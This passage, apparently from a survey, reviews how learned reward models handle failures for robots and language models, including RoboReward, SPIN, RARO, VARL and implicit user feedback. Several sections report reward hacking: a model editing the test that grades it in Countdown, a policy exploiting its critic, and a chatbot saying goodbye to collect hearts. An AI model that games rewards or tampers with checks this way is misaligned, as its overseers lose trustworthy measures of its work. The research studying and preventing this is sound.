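If the recordings contain few failures, developers can create them. *RoboReward* uses counterfactual relabeling, which keeps a successful video but changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure at "clean the pot", or a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. Language models propose the new instructions, and a vision-language model discards those that don't fit the video. The owner could similarly relabel a video of a cup going onto a plate as a failure at putting the cup in the sink.

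RoboReward also cuts successful videos short, keeping the original instruction but lowering the score. For example, a clip might end while a cup is still in the air. The training, validation and test sets together contain 54,135 examples, including the original successes, the attempts from RoboArena and the manufactured failures.

ReWiND plays successful videos backwards. Robometer does this too, with target scores that fall as the video runs in reverse. A reversed video of the cup task shows the gripper lifting the cup off the plate and carrying it away, so the model learns that progress can be lost.

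Liang and colleagues explain that each technique misses some kinds of failure. Clipped videos show unfinished tasks but not tasks done incorrectly. Reversed videos show setbacks, but a dropped cup does not look like a lifted cup played backwards. Relabeling teaches a model to use the instruction, but usually only at the level of the whole task. It can miss smaller errors, such as a cup placed beside the plate, where the instruction is the same and only one relation in the scene is wrong. None of these methods would turn a video of careful pouring into one of spilled nuts.

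Relabeling can produce a near miss if someone has demonstrated the same behavior as a success at another task. For example, a video of a robot opening the upper drawer, paired with the instruction to open the middle one, is the kind of failure that Robometer needed. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples. But RoboReward's relabeling was not enough. On the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95, the same as successes.

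To measure what the manufactured failures contributed, *RoboReward* trained its smaller model with and without them. The table gives the average error on the five-point scale. The training data for all three versions also included RoboArena, which contains real failures.

| Training data | All test videos | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
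| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The overall gain from training on manufactured failures is large, but most of the test sets contain failures made by the same process, which gives the model an advantage. On RoboArena, where the failures happened naturally, training on manufactured failures made no meaningful difference. It may still help when no real failures are available for a robot.

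RoboReward-8B, the larger version, was good enough to train real robots. With it as the reward, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When a person judged every attempt instead, the success rates reached 75% and 90%. With Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, as the reward, they reached only 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

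The evidence on ReWiND is harder to interpret. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured how well models ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. ReWiND scored 0.01 and Robometer 0.64. But a larger version of ReWiND's network also scored 0.01 when they trained it with Robometer's objectives and data. So ReWiND probably scored low because its network wasn't pretrained, and the result isn't evidence against reversed videos.

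### Which real failures are worth collecting

Real failures help even when a model already learns from manufactured ones. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained one version of Robometer without failed attempts but with reversed videos and mismatched instructions. Adding the failed attempts raised τ from 0.54 to 0.64 on new robots and scenes. In a smaller experiment in simulation, adding 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes raised τ from 0.74 to 0.92. On the real robots, value-order correlation barely changed (from 0.95 to 0.94), because that test uses only successful videos.

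Researchers still have to choose which failures to record. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared four sources of failures across five tabletop tasks.

| Source | How the failures arise | Recordings per task |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided robot | An operator moves the arm through a mistake, resets the scene and replays the motion | 5 |
| Policy attempts | The robot tries the task by itself | 20 |
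| Human video | A person makes the mistake by hand | 20 |
| Simulation | Software alters a successful run in a virtual copy of the scene | 30 |

The hand-guided failures took the most work per recording, and the simulated ones took the least. The researchers adapted Robometer with each source of failures separately, then used each adapted model to train a real robot on three of the tasks: removing a lid, pouring, and stacking cups. The average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted models.

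Hand-guided failures gave the highest average, but the sources ranged only from 36 to 44 successes in 60 trials each, which is too narrow to rank them with any confidence. The results do suggest that a video of a person's hand putting the cup in the wrong place can help a robot, so its owner may not need to guide the arm through mistakes.

In a cup-stacking task, training with the original, unadapted Robometer reduced the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. In one example, Robometer gave about half the full score before the robot had moved anything, apparently because some cups were already stacked.

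The improvement over the original model doesn't come from failures alone. The adapted models also learned from successful demonstrations of the same tasks, which could have helped by themselves. During training on the robot, a person also labelled every attempt as a success or failure, and the reward combined that label with the model's score. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the sources requiring little effort can compete with the one requiring a lot than of how much failures help in total.

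More failures sometimes made the reward worse. When tested on recordings of other policies, ten of the robot's own attempts per task were as useful as five hand-guided recordings, but 20 left Robometer worse than it was without adaptation. Simulated failures helped up to about ten per task and did harm at 25 or more. Larger sets also meant longer training, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues can't tell whether the set size or the training time caused the harm. Realistic graphics made no difference with five simulated recordings per task, but with ten, only the realistic version improved the reward.

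They also gave GVL examples of failure, but its accuracy barely changed. This conflicts with the gains Tian and colleagues reported. The results may differ because the two groups used different general models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Prompting a model with failures may be less reliable than training it on them.

*RoboFailAtlas* tests whether it helps to tell the model what went wrong. Its collection includes 85,969 failed runs, and its developers annotated part of it with 36 types of failure, such as losing a grip. They trained one reward model to predict progress and success, and another to predict the type and outcome of each failure as well. The second model's reward was

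change in progress + final success − penalties for predicted failures

They then trained policies on five simulated tasks. The starting policy succeeded 38.0% of the time. Training with the simulator's own success signal raised this to 40.8%, the reward based on progress and success raised it to 40.0%, and the reward with penalties raised it to 50.6%. Both learned rewards were trained on the same failed runs, so the benefit here came from the extra labels and the penalties based on them. A penalty for losing the grip can help the robot learn which part of an attempt to change, whereas a signal of success or failure at the end treats all failed attempts alike.

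### Good scores and poor rewards

The two reward models in *RoboFailAtlas* recognised success on recorded runs almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.9952 and 0.9949, but the model with the lower score produced much better policies.

Other evidence on whether such tests predict results is mixed. *RoboReward* reports a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it. Across 15 combinations of reward and task on a real robot, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found correlations of only 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for detecting success, and neither was statistically significant. The *RoboReward* test used simulation and covered a wide range of model quality because it included models from early in training. An offline test may identify a broken reward but not the best of several reasonable ones. In the real-robot comparison, such a test did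 identify the original Robometer as a poor reward for the cup-stacking task.

In their survey, Liang and colleagues try to make the tests harder with a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots on 52 tasks. Labels mark the moments when a robot loses progress. The survey reports separately on judging a finished attempt and on following an attempt as it unfolds.

The best evaluators judged finished attempts well enough to choose which recordings to keep. When shown whole videos, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

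No evaluator reliably detected lost progress. When GPT-6.1 Sol flagged a setback in a whole video, it was right 74% of the time, but it missed about three quarters of setbacks. RoboReward-4B missed about 96%, partly because its five-point scale is too coarse to register small changes. Setbacks caused by putting an object in the wrong place were particularly hard to detect. General models detected dropped objects much more easily, and the specialised reward models detected at most half of the setbacks caused by wrong placements.

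Training on more failures doesn't necessarily solve this. VLAC-Cut, which learned from recordings with failures, setbacks and recoveries, was the best specialised model at detecting setbacks from a single camera. But in tests of actions that had no effect or broke the instruction, at least half of the failed attempts earned final scores typical of a success. None of the evaluators could indicate when the camera's view was too poor to judge. A policy trained against such a reward could learn to hide the plate, as the arm in Xu and Denil's early experiment hid its cubes.

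### Asking a general model instead

Perhaps developers don't need robot failures at all. A vision-language model has already learned from a vast amount of material, which includes accidents and mistakes, and may only need the right question. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show such a model a video along with a statement that the robot in it completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. The reward is

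r_t = log p("True" | the video up to frame t, the instruction)

The method never has the model give a percentage, because smaller models are poor at producing accurate numbers. It needs no training and no examples from the owner, so it takes about as little effort to set up as a reward can.

On 497 successful recordings, TOPReward's value-order correlation was 0.942, compared with 0.858 for Robometer and 0.316 for GVL with the same underlying model. Chen and colleagues also used the reward to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations when training real robots. On one task, this raised the number of successes from seven to ten out of ten trials.

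But the high correlation was measured on successes, where a score that simply rose with time would have done even better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure tests only order in time, and they separately check whether the score falls when the instruction doesn't match the video. Tests that include failures are less favourable to TOPReward. In the comparison by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, its τ was 0.13, well below Robometer's 0.64. In the benchmark from Liang and colleagues, it picked the most complete attempt less often than random choice would.

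Larger systems provide the best argument for using a general model. On the same benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a τ of 0.695 for finished attempts, compared with 0.572 for the best specialised reward model. General knowledge can evidently replace some examples of robot failures for ranking finished attempts, but it hasn't yet solved the problem of the object in the wrong place, which a policy could exploit.

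### Fifty questions

A person can also label failures as the policy produces them. In 2019, Singh and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to VICE for this purpose. At fixed intervals, the robot looked back over the states it had visited since the last question and showed the user the one that the classifier rated most likely to be a success. The user's answer turned that state into a new labelled training example.

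A few questions were enough because they were about the states most likely to be false positives. A robot typically passed through tens of thousands of states while learning a task, but the user answered only about 50 questions.

The questions also reduced the number of success examples needed. With camera images, VICE usually needed about 50,000, whereas Singh and colleagues used 80 pictures for the mug task. An earlier method that learned from people's comparisons of behaviour needed about a thousand answers, even in simulation and without images.

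The same approach should suit the drawer task. Wrong-object failures there are nearly as common as successes and score almost as high, so a person who labelled the highest-scoring attempts would soon find one. Luo and colleagues did not test this, but they trained a success classifier on labelled outcomes from the simulator. The classifier gave wrong-object failures low scores, and training on its scores raised the success rate without making those failures more common.

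They also use labels in a check before training. They run the initial policy, sort its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and compare the average rewards. If the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. It was correct in all nine of their experiments, although they made two of the predictions after training.

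For a real robot, a person could do the sorting by watching a few hundred videos. But the check covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to count separately. Singh and colleagues' questions don't require anyone to anticipate the failures, because the policy itself produces the ones that the classifier wrongly accepts.

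## Does the same problem arise for language models trained on good answers?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual way to teach a language model from examples, uses only good answers. Given a question x and a demonstrated answer y, it adjusts the model p to make y more probable. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write the loss as

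−E[ log p(y | x) ]

Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 6?" and the demonstrated answer is "102". A model that gives this answer 80% of the time has a loss of −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The other 20% could go to "17 × 6 = 102", which is just as good, or to "62", which comes from forgetting to carry the 4. The loss is 0.22 either way. Making one answer more probable makes the others less probable in total, but nothing in the data indicates which of them should become less probable.

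If the model could match the demonstrators perfectly, it would be as good as they are and this wouldn't matter. With limited data it can't, and the theorem on learning from correct demonstrations shows that maximum likelihood, the SFT objective, can then fail. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a model trained this way has no objective for comparing possible next steps once its output strays from the demonstrations.

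### Using the model's own answers as failures

Chen and colleagues fill the gap with answers that the model writes itself. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already had SFT and repeats two steps:

1. The current model, p_t, answers the questions in the dataset, giving an answer y′ to each.
2. A copy of the model, p, trains to prefer the demonstrated answer y to y′, and then replaces p_t.

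The loss in step 2 is log(1 + e^(−m)), where

m = λ log[ p(y | x) / p_t(y | x) ] − λ log[ p(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x) ]

The margin m grows as the new model raises the probability of y relative to y′. A smaller λ lets each round change the model more. As with GAIL, training stops changing the model once its answers are indistinguishable from the demonstrators'.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 questions from data the model had already been trained on. More supervised fine-tuning added less than 1%. The first round of SPIN added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later gains were smaller still. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations limits how well the model can perform.

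SPIN also penalises correct answers. With ideal training, the next model is

p_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · [ p_data(y | x) / p_t(y | x) ]^(1/λ)

where p_data is the demonstrators' distribution. Suppose demonstrators write "102" 30% of the time and "17 × 6 = 102" the other 70%, while the model writes them 80% and 20% of the time. With λ = 2, one round cuts the probability of "102" from 80% to 57%, though the answer is right.

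That is harmless when the probability moves to another correct answer, but real training doesn't reliably move it there. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tried a method closely related to SPIN on DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds to prefer the demonstrated answers to its own. Its accuracy was 42.3% after SFT and 36.9% after the best of the three rounds. If the model was right about as often on the training problems, about 40% of the answers it learned to reject were correct.

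### A critic that can declare a tie

Cai and colleagues' own method, RARO, has one language model play both a policy and a critic:

1. The policy reasons about a question and answers it.
2. The critic sees this answer beside the expert's, reasons about both, and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly, and the policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer. A tie earns each of them a fixed amount.
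4. An algorithm called GRPO updates the model in both roles. It compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that earned more than the group's average.

Allowing ties keeps the policy's reward from becoming random when the critic can't tell the answers apart. With the best settings on DeepMath, a tie gave the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. Guessing would give the critic only 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie, and the policy then gets a steady 0.6.

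The table compares RARO with SFT and with training that uses a verifier, a program that checks whether each answer is right. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The poetry score is how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the expert's.

| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
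| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

These are large gains for a method trained without labelled failures. RARO comes closest to the verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer takes only a little arithmetic. On DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem, the gap is nearly nine points. This suggests that the critic's ability to find mistakes limits how good the reward can be.

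The policy also exploited the critic. In early versions it cycled through a fixed set of tricks, because the critic forgot the old ones while learning to resist the latest. Cai and colleagues therefore draw half of the critic's comparisons from a store of past answers. Removing that store lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's DeepMath score from 41.3% to 35.4%, no better than SFT.

### Style is an easier clue than correctness

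A critic trained to find the expert's answer can do so without judging which answer is right. Suppose the expert is always right and the policy is right half the time. A critic that judges only correctness identifies the expert in half of the pairs and declares a tie, which earns 0.55, in the rest. Its average reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.78. When the policy is right 90% of the time, that average falls to about 0.60. A critic that recognises the expert's phrasing earns 1 in both cases, so the incentive to rely on style grows as the policy improves, just as the robot's discriminator gained more from memorising the position of a spoon.

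Fanconi and colleagues measured the effect with their method, R-AIRL. It trains a separate critic D to score an answer's working, and the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), the same form that VICE uses. After a warm-up for the critic, each round updates the critic three times and the policy once. When the critic was trained only to separate expert text from policy text, its reward correlated weakly with correctness (0.18). A 3-billion-parameter model trained on that reward solved 31% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

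They changed the critic's examples in two ways. First, they labelled the policy's working as positive if its final answer agreed with the expert's and negative otherwise, so the policy's style appeared in both positive and negative examples. Second, they damaged copies of the expert's working, for instance by changing a number or turning a plus into a minus, and used these as negatives, so the expert's style appeared in both too.

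Agreement produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy from 31% to 56% and the reward's correlation with correctness to 0.47. The damaged copies hardly changed accuracy, but they raised the correlation with correctness to 0.54, made the reward better at ranking answers, and lowered its correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

The full R-AIRL method beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% with R-AIRL and 70.1% with SFT. The count slightly overstates R-AIRL's advantage, because Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward and took the best for each combination. The version that scored only the end of an answer was usually the best. Scoring every token gave more detailed feedback but was unstable, and the same model reached only 38.4% with that version. In some runs the learned reward rose while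 accuracy did not.

R-AIRL is also less of a demonstration-only method than it appears, because it labels the policy's wrong answers as failures. It identifies them by checking agreement with a correct expert. All three datasets have short final answers, so this is the same test a verifier would apply. Using a verifier directly as the reward worked better in all nine combinations. Checking agreement wouldn't work for poetry, because two good poems have no final answer in common.

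The critic adds a score that remains useful after training. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat a random pick in 26 of 27 tests, by up to 17.4 points. The score can also indicate where an argument goes wrong. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted one arithmetic error into a correct solution, the sharpest drop in one critic's score fell within seven tokens of the error 80.6% of the time, against about 33% by chance. But that critic had seen the same kinds of errors in training.

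### Letting a verifier decide what is correct

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator for style and leave correctness to a verifier. The reward in their method, VARL, is

(1 if the answer passes the verifier, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the estimated probability that a human wrote the answer. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks.

Their bug-fixing experiment tested the two signals separately. Human programmers usually fix a bug with a small edit. With the discriminator alone, the model learned to make small edits but did not fix more bugs. It fixed more bugs with the verifier alone, but tended to rewrite the whole program. VARL raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. The discriminator alone should have raised accuracy if it had learned what makes a fix correct.

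A discriminator can even learn the wrong parts of style. When Damani and colleagues trained one on the full text of short stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. They had better results when they gave the discriminator only another language model's summary of each story's plot, style and tone.

The discriminator can also protect against a faulty verifier. In a version of Countdown where the model could edit the test that graded it, training on the verifier alone led to tampering in more than 96% of answers. VARL reduced tampering to 1%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%. About 10% of the demonstrations contained tampering. If 90% of the policy's passing answers also contain tampering, the best possible discriminator gives those answers a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and gives answers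 without tampering 0.9. This protection depends on most of the demonstrations being free of tampering.

### When users say nothing

Chatbots collect another kind of positive example. A user may react to a helpful message with a heart, or copy it into a document. Most users do neither, and their silence doesn't show whether they found the message helpful.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a reward model trained at Meta that treated messages without positive feedback as failures. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, and trained the reward model to predict the label. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on this reward, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts.

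Then they optimised a chatbot against the reward model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. With the largest weight on hearts, users gave 28% more of them, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have one. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals.

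The probability of a reaction is a product:

P(reaction | x) = P(satisfied | x) × P(reacts | satisfied, x)

Suppose a factual answer satisfies 90% of users, and 0.05% of those satisfied users leave a heart. A warm farewell satisfies 60%, and 0.4% of those leave one. The factual answer then gets hearts from 0.045% of all users and the farewell from 0.24%, so the farewell's reward is more than five times higher. Elkan and Noto's correction can't change that order, because it assumes that every satisfied user is equally likely to react.

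Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, drop this assumption. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate y, the probability that a response satisfies the user, and another to estimate t, the probability that the user would act on being satisfied. If the user did nothing, the probability that they were satisfied anyway is

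y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose an answer has a 0.8 probability of being good before we see whether the user copies it, and users never copy bad answers. In casual chat, where users might copy 10% of good answers, seeing that the user didn't copy this one lowers the probability only to 0.78. For a request where users might copy 90% of good answers, it lowers the probability to 0.29. Training alternates between computing these probabilities and using them as labels.

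The table shows how well three reward models recovered the true labels in three datasets, measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Dataset | Silence counts as failure | Non-negative PU estimator | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Not treating silence as failure brings much of the gain on the first two datasets, and modelling who reacts adds more on the third. But the silence in these tests was artificial, because Wang and colleagues took datasets with complete labels and hid some of the labels. The lowest share of satisfied users reacting that they tested was 10%, far above what Meta's 0.1% of messages suggests.

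A harder problem is that the data reveal only the product of y and t. If users copy 8% of a certain kind of response, perhaps 80% are satisfied and 10% of those copy it, or 10% are satisfied and 80% of those copy it. Both explanations fit the logs equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but more logs of the same kind can't show whether they are. The robot had the same problem when its owner never labelled a blue cup.

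*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a small model that learns from a larger one. The larger model answers each question once, and that answer is the positive example. The small model then writes several answers of its own, which are unlabeled, and scores them with the positive example in view. Kou and colleagues give every answer a share of the training target that rises with its score, rather than treating low-scoring answers as failures, since some may be correct in a different way. The shares add up to 1, so training still favours one of the answers even if all of them are wrong.

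### Correct samples, incorrect samples or both

When a verifier is available, developers can reinforce a model's correct answers, penalise its incorrect ones, or do both.

Suppose a model solves a problem by correct method A 30% of the time and by correct method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60% of the time. If training happens to reinforce only A until it reaches 60%, and B and wrong answers stay in the same ratio to each other, B falls to about 6%. If training instead penalises wrong answers until they fall to 20%, and A and B stay in the same ratio, A also rises to 60%, but B doubles to 20%.

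*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports this pattern in real training. With correct samples only, the model's entropy fell quickly and its answers became shorter. With incorrect samples only, entropy stayed higher and answers grew longer, but the reward on the training problems improved more slowly.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from incorrect samples alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that penalising them is surprisingly effective. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* disputes the idea that penalising errors extends the range of problems a model can solve. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On one 7-billion-parameter model, training only on incorrect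 samples matched but did not beat DAPO, an established reinforcement learning method, at pass@32. The paper concludes that any advantage is limited to certain models and that training needs both correct and incorrect samples.

A tie at pass@32 doesn't show that two models are equally varied. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with one correct method that it uses 40% of the time therefore gets the same score as a model with four correct methods that it uses 10% of the time each. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference in variety that pass@k missed. After training with GRPO, a model's correct solutions were 15% less varied in their wording than the comparison model's, yet neither model consistently scored higher at pass@8 or pass@32 on GSM8K. At pass@1, the less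 varied model scored higher. GRPO normally learns from both correct and incorrect samples, so including failures does not guarantee variety.

The kind of failure matters as well. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. It also cites a surprising result that training directly on wrong reasoning can improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem, possibly because wrong solutions usually contain many correct steps, as those in PRM800K do. The paper's own method trains a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions. For 17 × 6, a useful wrong solution would be one that omits carrying the 4 and gets 62.
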